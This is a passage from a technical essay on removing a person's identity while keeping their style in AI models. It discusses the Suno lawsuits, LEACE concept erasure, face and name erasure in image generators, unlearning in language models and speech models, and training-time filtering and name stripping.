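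Isbell and the others are suing over the use of their identities and make no copyright claim. They rely on the right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their identity, and on an Illinois law about biometric data such as voiceprints. Sixteen more musicians and estates joined them on 24 November. Because of the new filing, the judge then denied Suno's earlier motion to dismiss the case, which doesn't look like a ruling on the merits. Elvis Presley's estate and other rights holders sued Suno separately in California on 6 November. According to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026), they rely on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses, but they also allege copyright infringement, so their case is only partly about identity.

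### How much style can stay without the person

Suppose a developer wants a representation Z of a text that contains as much as possible about its style S and nothing about the person P who wrote it. Information theory gives a limit on what Z can contain.

The entropy H(S) measures uncertainty about the style in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes/no question with equally likely answers. H(S|P) is the average uncertainty about the style that remains once the person is known. The mutual information I(Z;S) is the number of bits by which Z reduces uncertainty about the style. If Z carries no information about the person, then I(Z;P) = 0, and

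I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;S,P) = I(Z;P) + I(Z;S|P) = I(Z;S|P) ≤ H(S|P)

The first step holds because Z contains at least as much information about the style and the person together as about the style alone. The next step splits that joint information into what Z contains about the person, which is zero, and what it adds about the style once the person is known. The last step holds because Z can't remove more uncertainty about the style than remains once the person is known.

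Z can therefore contain at most H(S|P) bits of information about style, where H(S|P) is the variation in style that remains within one person's writing. If the developer allows Z to contain some information about the person, the same steps give I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;P) + H(S|P). Each bit of information about style beyond H(S|P) then requires at least one bit of information about who wrote the text.

For example, take eight equally likely authors and three yes/no traits: whether they use semicolons, whether they follow short sentences with a very long one, and whether they address the reader directly. Each author has a different combination and never departs from it, so the three traits together identify the author. Knowing the author also determines all three traits, so H(S|P) = 0. Removing all information about the author from a representation therefore removes all information about the style. But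 if the developer keeps only one trait, such as whether the author uses semicolons, four of the eight authors remain possible, and keeping two traits leaves two authors.

Real authors are less regular, so H(S|P) is above zero. Suppose each of the eight authors keeps to each habit in 90% of texts, independently of the other habits. H(S|P) is then 3 × 0.47, or about 1.4 bits out of a total of 3.

A developer may not be able to get even this much, because the bound is only an upper limit. For instance, Z could record which habits the author broke in a given text. This carries no information about the author, but by itself it carries none about the style either, since half of the authors break their semicolon habit by using a semicolon and the other half by leaving it out.

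Most people seem to have several writing styles. Yadav and colleagues measured this variation in 40,000 real authors from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They represented each author as one or more clusters of similar texts, and chose the number of clusters that best predicted texts they had held back. A single cluster was best for 21% of authors, two to four for 61%, and five or more for 18%.

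However, allowing for several clusters also made it easier to identify the author of a new text. An author's range of styles is apparently personal too. Pellow might be curt about the council and rambling about her garden, and regular readers might recognise her in both. So a developer can't assume that a feature is safe to keep just because it varies within her writing.

### Erasing identity with LEACE

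Belrose and colleagues (2023) derived LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a formula for removing a concept from a representation while changing the representation as little as possible. Suppose a developer has representations of many newspaper columns and knows which of them Pellow wrote. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight and adds up the results. Once the developer has used LEACE to erase Pellow's authorship from the representations, no linear classifier can use them to detect her columns any better than by giving the same answer every time.

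Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when every group has the same average representation, which here means that the average for Pellow's columns equals the average for everyone else's. This is the same as saying that no number in the representation has any covariance with the label "by Pellow". A developer could achieve that by setting every number to zero, but this would destroy everything else as well. LEACE uses the smallest change that works, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new representations:

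r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the mean representation. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. Q keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. If the data already have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, W changes nothing, and the formula just deletes one direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for a yes/no concept.

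In that simple case, one can calculate by hand what happens to a style. Suppose a representation contains only two uncorrelated numbers, s and t, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The number s measures a habit of style, such as how much a writer varies sentence length, and has a correlation of 0.3 with the label "by Pellow".

If t has no correlation with the label, LEACE deletes s completely. No other linear method could keep any of s, because any mixture that contains some of s would still correlate with the label. With a correlation of 0.3, the label explains only 9% of the variance in s, but LEACE still removes all of s.

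Now suppose that t has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, perhaps because it mostly encodes the byline. LEACE deletes the direction (0.3, 0.9), and what remains is proportional to s − t/3. Subtracting a third of t exactly cancels the correlation between s and the label, since 0.3 − 0.9/3 = 0. The surviving share of the style variance is

1 − 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.9

so about 90% of it survives.

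A stronger identity signal makes erasure less damaging because t gives the eraser a separate measurement of identity, which it can subtract from s. Without t, identity and style are in the same number, so the eraser can't remove one without removing the other. Whether real networks have dedicated identity features like t is an empirical question.

A dedicated feature can't preserve a style that identifies its author by itself. Let a be the correlation between s and the label. Because s and t are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the label add up to at most 1, so at most 1 − a² of the style variance can survive. This limit is a linear counterpart of H(S|P). It is 91% at a = 0.3 but under 10% at a = 0.95.

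Belrose and colleagues' experiments show that the damage from erasing a concept depends on the concept. When they erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on parts of speech to predict text. If a model relied equally on Pellow's identity to write in her style, erasing that identity would damage the style similarly.

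### What a linear guarantee leaves behind

LEACE only protects against linear classifiers. Suppose Pellow writes four sentences of 6 words followed by one of 76, and a rival always writes sentences of 20 words. Both average 20 words, so a linear classifier that sees the length of a single sentence can't do better than a constant guess. But a classifier that measures how far the length is from 20 would identify Pellow every time. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless somebody knows in detail how the data was generated. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. Columns that Pellow writes later might therefore still identify her.

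He and colleagues also proved a result about traits associated with the thing to be erased. Suppose 90% of Pellow's columns contain a very long sentence, compared with 40% of other people's, and a developer wants to keep this trait but erase Pellow. Let m₁ be the average representation, after erasure, of columns with a very long sentence, and m₀ the average of those without one. Ideally, each of these averages would be the same for Pellow's columns as for other people's. Her overall average would then be 0.9m₁ + 0.1m₀, and everyone else's would be 0.4m₁ + 0.6m₀. LEACE makes these two overall averages equal, which requires m₁ = m₀, so a linear classifier can no longer detect the trait.

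The developer must therefore either lose the trait or leave some way to tell Pellow's columns from others that share it. He and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they applied LEACE to four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute among pictures that matched on the other attribute in the pair.

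Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the differences between groups that share the trait, so whatever the trait itself reveals remains. In the example, someone who knew only whether each column had a very long sentence could rank a column by Pellow above a column by someone else 75% of the time, counting ties as half, which is better than chance but wouldn't identify her. On chest X-rays, where He and colleagues wanted to keep a diagnosis and hide whether the patient had a chest tube, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost for linear classifiers.

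### Coarse and fine style

The usual reply to the view that style identifies people is a similar compromise. A developer could keep a person's coarse style, meaning habits that many people share, and drop the fine style that belongs to one person or very few. Short sentences, a chatty tone and a dislike of semicolons are coarse, so a model can use them without singling out Pellow. Each still carries some information about her, so this doesn't meet the zero-information standard, but it does meet the weaker and probably more sensible standard that nobody could pick her out.

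Suno puts this reply into practice when it replaces Taylor Swift with four genres, as does ChatGPT when it offers an author's "broad qualities". The musicians suing Suno don't seem to object to the use of coarse style either. Isbell and the others write that they claim no ownership of "any genre, style, or musical idea". They object instead to the commercial use of their names and identities.

Linguists disagree about whether fine style contains anything that coarse style doesn't. Yadav and colleagues describe William Labov's position that an idiolect is a combination of sociolects, the habits of the communities a person belongs to. If Labov is right, Pellow shares each of her habits with some group, such as people from Hull, former nurses or newspaper columnists, and only the combination is hers. The opposite position is that individual languages come first and a sociolect emerges from grouping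 them. Labov's position is more favourable to the reply, because a developer could then keep any of her habits as long as it didn't keep too many together.

The number of habits needed to identify a writer depends on how common each habit is. A habit that half of writers share, and that is independent of their other habits, halves the number of candidates. Ten such habits would reduce a million writers to about a thousand, and twenty would leave about one. In practice it takes more, because real habits are correlated and people don't follow them consistently. But it takes fewer if some of the habits are rare. If one writer in a thousand calls readers "you lot", that phrase narrows the field about as much as ten habits that half of writers share.

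Several coarse descriptions can therefore combine into a fine one. When the plaintiffs gave Suno the name of Lowery's band Camper Van Beethoven, the resulting description included quirky late-1980s alternative rock, folk-rock, and occasional accordion and fiddle. Many bands fit each part of that description, but far fewer fit all of it. Wang gives a similar example from outside writing, in which gender, birth date and postcode together were enough to identify 63% of the US population in 2000 census data.

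Whether a style identifies someone also depends on who is reading and which group of people they are considering. Thousands of people in Britain may write short, chatty sentences without semicolons, but Pellow might be the only one on the staff of her newspaper. Her editor could still recognise her from a style too coarse to identify her to a stranger.

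## The view that a person can be removed after training

Most people who want a developer to remove them from a model will find out that they are in it only after it has been trained. Suppose Ruth Pellow discovers that a picture generator can draw her face, or that a language model can describe her quarrel with her brother. Retraining without her data would cost about as much as the original training, and the developer might have to retrain again if someone else asked the following week. Researchers who favour removal after training therefore try to remove one person by making a small change to the finished model.

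Removal methods have some impressive results. One erased a hundred celebrities from a picture model in about four seconds while leaving a hundred others recognisable, and another stopped a speech model from copying ten people's voices. But the tests used ordinary requests, where a tester typed the person's name, supplied a photograph or played a recording, and then checked the output. They don't show that the person stays removed when somebody sets out to recover them.

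### Erasing a name from a picture model

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023. It is now mostly of historical interest, but many later methods borrow from it. At each step of drawing a picture, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image. Let ε\*(z, t, c) be the original model's prediction for the noisy image z at step t with the prompt c, and let ε\*(z, t) be its prediction with an empty prompt. ESD fine-tunes a copy of the model so that, when the prompt is the unwanted name c, the copy predicts

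ε\*(z, t) − η[ε\*(z, t, c) − ε\*(z, t)]

The part in brackets is what the name adds to the prediction, and η controls how strongly the training reverses it. Suppose that, for one number in the image, the original model predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with "Ruth Pellow". If η is 1, ESD trains the copy to predict 0.3 for her name, so the name steers the picture away from her face as strongly as it used to steer towards it.

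This leaves open what the model should draw instead. Concept ablation, another method from 2023, maps the name to a more general phrase, called an anchor. The training target is ε\*(z, t, cₐ), the original model's prediction for the anchor cₐ. The developer still has to choose the anchor. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Barack Obama" could become "Person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the replacement should be. For Pellow, the anchor "newspaper columnist" would keep her occupation, which "woman" would drop.

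Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, replaces the training with a calculation. A prompt enters a picture model through its cross-attention layers, where tables of weights convert the vector for each word into numbers that guide the drawing. UCE adds a change Δ to each of these tables W. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* gives the quantity that Δ has to minimise:

‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC₊‖² + ‖(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀‖²

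C₁ contains the vectors for the names to erase, C₊ the vectors for their anchors, and C₀ the vectors for the names to keep. The first term is small if the erased names give the results their anchors used to give. The second is small if the kept names give the same results as before. Since both terms are sums of squares, a program can solve for the best Δ directly.

The second term protects only the names on the list, and no developer could list everyone who might be affected. Suppose UCE erases Pellow alone, her name's vector c₁ has length 1, and the vectors of all the kept names are at right angles to it. The smallest change that makes both terms zero then shifts the result for every other name x in proportion to c₁ · x, its overlap with hers. If an unlisted columnist's name has an overlap of 0.3, the result for that name moves 30% as far as Pellow's, in the same direction.

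### A hundred celebrities

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure* multiplies W by a single rotation P instead of adding Δ to it, which preserves the length of every column and the angles between them. The paper bases this choice on a small demonstration with a picture of a cat. Halving the weights in the cross-attention tables hardly affected the cat. Rotating all the columns of a table together changed what the picture showed, while rotating each column separately ruined the picture. One example is thin support for a general principle, but the method works well.

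When there are many names to erase, matching each one exactly to its anchor creates conflicts. The method instead rotates the whole space spanned by the erased names towards the space spanned by the anchors. It still matches the kept names one by one because they need finer control. In the test with a hundred celebrities, matching the erased names one by one left 7.59% of the pictures of those people recognisable, while rotating the whole space left 3.44%.

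The table shows how often an automatic celebrity detector identified the right person in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each prompt asked for a celebrity by name.

| Method | Erased people recognised (10 erased) | Kept people recognised (10 erased) | Erased people recognised (100 erased) | Kept people recognised (100 erased) | Time to erase 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 94.43% | 97.51% | 99.17% | 97.51% | – |
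| Concept ablation | 25.52% | 87.29% | 0.80% | 11.13% | 5,400 s |
| ESD | 9.83% | 34.86% | 18.84% | 24.16% | 1,800 s |
| UCE | 2.45% | 90.89% | 58.67% | 76.79% | 2.1 s |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 0.61% | 96.92% | 3.44% | 94.42% | 4.3 s |

Concept ablation erased a hundred people very well, but it also erased nearly everybody else. UCE did well with ten people but failed to erase most of a hundred. Orthogonal Concept Erasure removed the targeted people and kept the others, although its lead over the best earlier methods is small. Two of those methods, MACE and SPEED, left 8% and 5% of the targeted faces recognisable and kept about 92% and 93% of the others.

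The hundred kept celebrities are a fair test of general damage, but the people most at risk are those who resemble the target and whom nobody thought to protect. To test the effect on these people, Chatthee and colleagues erased Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham, and measured the change in pictures of 50 other celebrities whose names they had withheld from every method. They found that existing methods can preserve ordinary scenes well and still damage pictures of close peers, such as Will Smith when the target is Obama.

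Their own method limits how far a name can move. A "push" term penalises the model until the name's new representation is different enough from the old one. A "pull" term requires the name to keep at least 40% of its original similarity to the anchor, so a name that started at 0.5 must stay at 0.2 or above. They also tested the method on FLUX, a more modern picture model, with Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse as targets. A detector found the target in 1% of the pictures after their method, 33% after UCE and none after ESD. But ESD scored about six times worse on a measure of how much the other pictures had changed.

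### Removing only what is peculiar to one face

CARE, the method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that reduced the damage to pictures of Tom Cruise, tries to leave the shared face prior alone. It works on the values, which are the lists of numbers that each word contributes in cross-attention. Let t be the value for the name to erase, and let the M rows of B be the values for a few names to keep. CARE calculates a direction

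d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

and subtracts from each value v its component along d, provided that v is similar enough to t. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that vary a lot among the kept names.

For example, suppose a value has two numbers, the first describing faces in general and the second something particular to Bruce Lee. Let t = (1, 1), and suppose the kept names have an average square of 4 on the first number and 0 on the second. With γ = 0.2, the direction d is (1/4.2, 1/0.2), or about (0.24, 5). Removing the component along d therefore removes almost only the second number. The earlier method, AdaVD, uses t as the direction, so it removes equal amounts of both.

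*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* measures erasure with the CLIP score, an automatic rating of how well a picture matches its prompt. Bruce Lee's score fell from 30.77 in the original model to 20.67 with AdaVD and 18.42 with CARE. CARE also changed the other faces, including Cruise's, less than AdaVD did. The FID, where lower means less change, was 3.29 with CARE and 6.68 with AdaVD for Marilyn Monroe, 4.37 and 5.08 for Melania Trump, and 5.07 and 6.39 for Anne Hathaway.

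The results depend heavily on the settings. In a smaller run, lowering γ from 0.2 to 0.1 raised Lee's score from 17.19 to 30.01, which means CARE hardly erased him. Preserving names closely related to Lee also weakened the erasure, because CARE then protected part of what made him recognisable. Melania Trump was harder to separate from the other faces. Her score fell only from 29.80 to 21.90, and Hathaway's pictures changed slightly more than they did with AdaVD.

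CARE also leaves the model's weights unchanged, because it acts while the model generates an image. A company that runs the model on its own servers could use CARE to honour Pellow's request, but somebody with their own copy of the model could leave that step out.

### Why a style is harder to erase than a face

Researchers use the same methods to erase artists' styles, with weaker results. CARE lowered CLIP scores by 12.4, 10.0 and 7.9 points when it erased three celebrities, but by only 5.6, 4.4 and 2.1 points when it erased Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. Part of the gap probably comes from the measure, because a prompt for an artist's style usually also asks for a painting, and a painting in another style still matches that part of the prompt.

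It is also hard to tell whether a model has lost a style. Face recognisers are fairly reliable, so a tester can check whether a picture still shows Rihanna. For styles, Chatthee and colleagues had a general image model choose the most likely artist from a list of 1,119. A picture could pass that test by looking slightly more like a contemporary's work than Van Gogh's, even if most gallery visitors would still think of Van Gogh.

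They also measured how similar names were to the generic phrases chosen as their anchors. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average similarity was 0.65 for 50 artists' names and 0.48 for 50 celebrities' names. With random anchors, the averages were about the same, at 0.34 and 0.37. The comparison is rough because the phrases differ, but more of what the model associates with an artist's name seems to be generic than is the case for a celebrity's. That would fit the idea that a style is mostly a combination of habits that other people share.

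Style erasure is also nearly the opposite of removing the person and keeping the style. Van Gogh painted many self-portraits, so his name can produce his face as well as his way of painting. To keep only the style, a developer would have to stop the name from producing the face while a prompt for thick, swirling brushstrokes still worked. The usual test uses the prompt "a painting in the style of" the artist and counts the erasure as successful if the style doesn't appear. It doesn't check whether a description without the name would still produce the style.

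### Removing a face with a photograph

Few image models could draw Ruth Pellow from her name alone, because there are few captioned photographs of her. The greater risk to her is that somebody copies the photograph beside her column and gives it to a program that makes new pictures of the same face. Erasing her name from the model wouldn't prevent this, because the user never types it.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, showed that one photograph is enough to tell a model whom to remove. Their method, GUIDE, edits a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a face. A second network works backwards from Pellow's photograph to the code w that reproduces it. If w̄ is the average code, which gives an average face, then w − w̄ describes how she differs from average. GUIDE makes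 the model draw a different face for w, using as its target the code

w̄ − d(w − w̄)/‖w − w̄‖

The target lies on the far side of the average face, at a distance d, which Seo and colleagues set to 30. The average face itself would be a poor target for somebody who already looks fairly average.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the generator so that w produces the target face. A second term does the same for codes near w, because other photographs of Pellow have slightly different codes. A third keeps the output unchanged for random codes farther away. The process took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

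Seo and colleagues tested GUIDE on celebrities who were not in the generator's training data. They used a face recogniser to compare the pictures before and after unlearning. Similarity averaged 0.03 for the photograph used in the unlearning and 0.17 for other photographs of the same person, compared with 0.12 and 0.28 for a simpler version that aimed at the average face. So GUIDE removed most of a person's likeness using a single photograph, even though strict unlearning would have nothing to remove for someone outside the training data.

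GUIDE does much worse when it has to remove several people. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *SUGAR* that it pulled faces it should have left unchanged towards the average face. It also gives every erased person much the same replacement, which is a recognisable sign that the developer removed somebody. SUGAR therefore trains a small network to choose a different substitute for each person, keeping the rough structure of the face but changing it enough that a recogniser scores it as somebody else. It also estimates which of the generator's weights matter most for faces close to the erased ones, and penalises changes to those weights.

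Nguyen and colleagues asked 60 people to match original photographs to pictures from the edited models, choosing from five at a time. Participants recognised the kept faces 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. Guessing among five would give 20%, so they could presumably reject all five. With either method, most people couldn't match the erased faces.

SUGAR does less well on the automatic scores. With one celebrity erased, the kept celebrities had an average similarity of 0.71 to their earlier pictures, but with 50 erased this fell to 0.35. The erased faces scored 0.24, so by this measure the kept celebrities were not much better preserved than the erased ones. GUIDE scored 0.13 for the kept celebrities and −0.04 for the erased faces, so it erased faces more thoroughly but preserved the kept celebrities less well.

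Newer face generators are diffusion models, and some take a person's identity directly as input. Arc2Face, for instance, receives a list of 512 numbers from a face recogniser and draws that person in new poses. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted ESD's training target for it by replacing the empty prompt with another person, the anchor:

ε\*(z, t, cₐ) − η[ε\*(z, t, c) − ε\*(z, t, cₐ)]

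Here c is the identity to erase and cₐ is the anchor's. With η = 0, the model just learns to draw the anchor. A positive η pushes its output past the anchor, farther from the original face. In a test on ten people, similarity to the erased person was 0.56 with η = 0 and 0.30 with η = 1.5.

PIU picks an anchor whose similarity to the erased person is about 0.2. A very similar anchor would leave the person recognisable, and a very different one tends to spoil the images. Another term keeps the predictions for other people close to the original model's. Without it, those people's faces also drifted towards the anchor. PIU adjusts only 4.29% of the model's parameters, in the layers that responded most strongly to differences between people.

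Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues ran PIU separately for 50 people, starting from the original model each time. Similarity to the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while for everyone else it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. Since the anchor itself had a similarity of about 0.2, a score of 0.31 is close to what a different person would get. An adapted version of UCE reached only 0.59 for the erased people. WID, an earlier identity method, lowered their score to 0.32 but also lowered everyone else's to 0.44. PIU's results are the best balanced for a face generator, but they don't show what happens when 50 removals accumulate in one model.

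GUIDE and PIU both change the generator. *IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) changes only the image encoder, which turns the user's photograph into a vector for the generator. The method swaps a stranger's face into a photograph of the person to be removed, keeping the surroundings the same, and compares the vectors for the two versions. The entries that differ most are probably those that encode identity. IREU then retrains the encoder to alter those entries for the erased person and leave everyone else's vectors unchanged.

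This is a neat use of paired examples, because only the face differs within a pair. Selecting which parts of the vector to alter also matters. When a simpler version altered the whole vector to erase five people, portraits of them had a similarity of only 0.02 to the original photographs, but portraits of other people scored 0.01, so the system could no longer reproduce anyone. With IREU, the scores were 0.02 for the erased people and 0.53 for others. Other photographs of the erased people, which the method had not used, scored 0.15.

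Shi and colleagues also report that other portrait generators built for the same original encoder can use the edited one without further training. This makes the edit easy to deploy, but it may also make it easy to undo, because a user who has the original encoder could put it back.

### Removing facts from a language model

The obvious way to make a language model forget something is gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to raise its loss on that text, where ordinary training would lower it. Suppose the model gives probability p to the word "nurse" after "Before journalism, Ruth Pellow trained as a". The loss on that word is −log p, so raising the loss makes the model less likely to produce "nurse".

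Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each candidate a score, and each step of gradient ascent lowers the score of "nurse" in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.2 when p is 0.8 and the model is likely to give the answer, and it rises to 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01. The score therefore falls fastest after the model has stopped giving the answer, and it can keep falling because −log p has no upper limit. The same weights help to produce every other sentence, so the model loses its general ability too.

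*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a speech model when the researchers used gradient ascent to remove ten speakers. The gradient grew without limit and the training failed. Similarity to the ten speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.402, but similarity to other speakers also fell, from 0.649 to 0.437. A transcription program got 6.1% of the words wrong in the other speakers' speech, up from 2.1%.

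Negative preference optimisation, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, weakens the push as the model forgets. It treats each answer y in the forget set as one that the model should disprefer, and minimises the average of

−(2/β) log σ(−β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)])

Here π(y|x) is the model's current probability of answering question x with y, π₀(y|x) is that probability before unlearning, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and β is a positive number the developer chooses. With r = π/π₀, the expression simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + rᵝ), which can't fall below zero.

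Differentiating it gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by

2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ)

At the start r = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are identical. If β = 1 and the probability of "nurse" has fallen from 0.8 to 0.008, then r = 0.01 and the multiplier is about 0.02, so the push has nearly stopped. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 for much longer, and the method behaves like gradient ascent.

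This only slows the damage, so developers usually add a term for the retain set. They can continue ordinary training on those examples, or penalise any difference between the edited model's predictions and the original's. In Pellow's case, the retain set might include facts about other columnists, questions about Hull, and general text. As with UCE's list of names, the term directly protects only what somebody thought to include.

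Of the two best-known tests for removing people from language models, one uses invented people and the other uses real people. The first, TOFU, has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since no other text mentions these authors, the tester can fine-tune a second model on only the remaining ones and check whether the two models' answers have the same statistical pattern. This comparison comes close to the strict definition of unlearning. Zhang and colleagues reported reasonable results when forgetting 50% of TOFU's data, whereas earlier methods struggled with 10%.

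TOFU's facts entered the model in one short fine-tuning run, which may make them unusually easy to remove. A model learns about a real person from many documents during pretraining. RWKU therefore uses 200 famous people and gives the unlearning method only the person's name and the original model, with no forget set or retain set. It tests what the model still knows about the target, and also about closely related people and topics, to check whether unlearning damaged other knowledge. RWKU's setup is closer to Pellow's situation than TOFU's, except that she is much less famous than the people it uses.

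Neither TOFU nor RWKU can show whether a model keeps a person's style after forgetting the person. TOFU's invented authors have birthplaces, parents and book titles but no books, so nobody can test whether a model that has forgotten one of them still writes like that author. RWKU tests a model's knowledge of facts about famous people, not its ability to imitate their prose.

### Removing a voice

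Speech gives the clearest case of an edit doing something that retraining can't. Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox, which can copy a voice from a few seconds of sound, on a large collection of English speech. They then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers, which is exact unlearning by definition. The similarity between its generated speech and those speakers' voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the new model could copy their voices from a sample as it would any stranger's.

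Their own method, teacher-guided unlearning, trains the model to ignore the sample when it comes from one of the ten. The original VoiceBox can read a text without a sample, in a voice that depends on its random starting noise. Kim and colleagues use these readings as the training target, so that the edited model should read a text in an arbitrary voice when it is given a recording of an erased speaker. Training continues as before for everyone else.

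Similarity to the ten speakers fell to 0.169, about the same as between recordings of two different people. For speakers the method was meant to leave alone, it fell only from 0.649 to 0.631, and the speech stayed clear, with 2.5% of words wrong compared with 2.1% before. The simpler sample-guided method reduced similarity for these other speakers to 0.523. Lee and colleagues later tried that method on F5-TTS, with severe side effects. Teacher-guided unlearning also worked for a speaker who was not in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

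The random voice is deliberate, because if the model always raised Pellow's pitch by the same amount, a user could lower it again and get her voice back. But a random voice may also lose her delivery, which a developer might want to keep. Of the methods for removing a person from a finished model, Lee and colleagues' alternative, TruS, comes closest to keeping the style without the person. It needs no retraining. It steers the internal activity that is specific to the speaker and aims to preserve other attributes, such as prosody and emotion.

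Kim and colleagues raise the problem that some people sound alike. If a developer makes a model refuse to copy Pellow's voice, it may also refuse to copy the voice of a woman from Hull who sounds like her, even though that woman never asked for this. The same problem applies to faces and prose.

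## The view that the separation must be made during training

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned about Ruth Pellow, so the developer has to find that information in the weights before removing it. Some researchers think the work should start earlier. The developer can avoid the search by never training the model on Pellow, or by making it store what it learns about her in a part that the developer can delete.

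*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to make the separation during training. A network can memorise a sentence by using whatever is peculiar to that sentence, or by slightly shifting the general features it uses for other text. The paper proves that, in a mathematical setting where both are possible, memorising natural text shifts the general features. Removing the sentence after training therefore risks damaging those features.

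The experiments support this view well for broad subjects such as biology, but hardly any of them involve individual people. The view is also more convincing for facts than for style, because a user can often show a model a style it never learned.

### Leaving the person out

The simplest method is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out a topic rather than a person. They removed text on biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for a list of biology terms. The strictest version dropped any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the collection. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of these documents and put the harmless ones back.

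Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, which was over ten times better than existing methods applied after training.

Searching for "Ruth Pellow" would be an even easier first step, but it might remove a whole page of local news because one paragraph mentions her. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of documents. This removes more of the unwanted ability for the same damage to other abilities, and it works even with imperfect labels. The paper still calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because its classifier identifies tokens related to a subject, which aren't always the ones that teach the dangerous ability.

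In Pellow's case, filtering has the same drawback as strict unlearning, because leaving out her columns also leaves out her style. If the developer keeps the columns and leaves out only what others wrote about her, the model can still learn about Hull and nursing from them.

The developer of an image model may not have to find every example. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate a named person or art style. The researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of several hundred names, scored their resemblance to the training images, and found that resemblance jumped at a threshold of between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the kind of picture. Pellow, with a few captioned photographs, would be far below that.

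The estimate assumes that people with many pictures and people with few are otherwise comparable. A direct test would require retraining a model with different numbers of pictures of the same person, which Verma and colleagues estimate could cost $10 million for a single name. Counting the pictures is also difficult, because on average only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name showed that person or style.

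### Stripping out the names

A developer could instead keep Pellow's columns and remove her name. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and so on in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The same name gets the same placeholder throughout a document, so the text still makes sense. But the numbering restarts in each document, so the placeholders don't connect a profile of Pellow with one of her columns.

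Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained names. The largest run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, the ordinary model got 33.8% right and the one trained without names got 3.7%. When the question came with a passage to read, the model trained without names did better, 45.6% against 38.9%. It also did better on three tests of common sense. So without names in its training text, the model lost most of its facts about named things but kept its general skill.

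This method comes closer than any other here to training on a style without the person. Pellow's short sentences and her "you lot" would stay in the data, but her byline would be removed. But Cohen and colleagues tested facts and reasoning, not style. Their system also replaces names in the user's prompt, so a request for a column in the style of Ruth Pellow would reach the model as a request for one in the style of PERSON1. The user would have to describe the style instead.

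The program also missed 10–13% of the names, and some descriptions identify a person without naming them, such as a reference to the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tries to address both problems by fine-tuning a model on medical or legal documents without training it to predict names or words that identify someone indirectly. For a columnist, this could exclude many words, since "you lot" might count as identifying.

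### Steering what the model learns into a removable part

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that, unlike filtering, keeps the data and controls which part of the network learns from it.

In ordinary training, the program calculates how much each unit of the network contributed to the error on an example. It works backwards from the loss L, and the result, called the gradient, determines how the weights change. Gradient routing adds a multiplier α to each connection. If G(v) is the gradient at unit v, then G(L) = 1 and

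G(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum covers all the units u that v feeds into. With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 stops the gradient from passing back along that connection.
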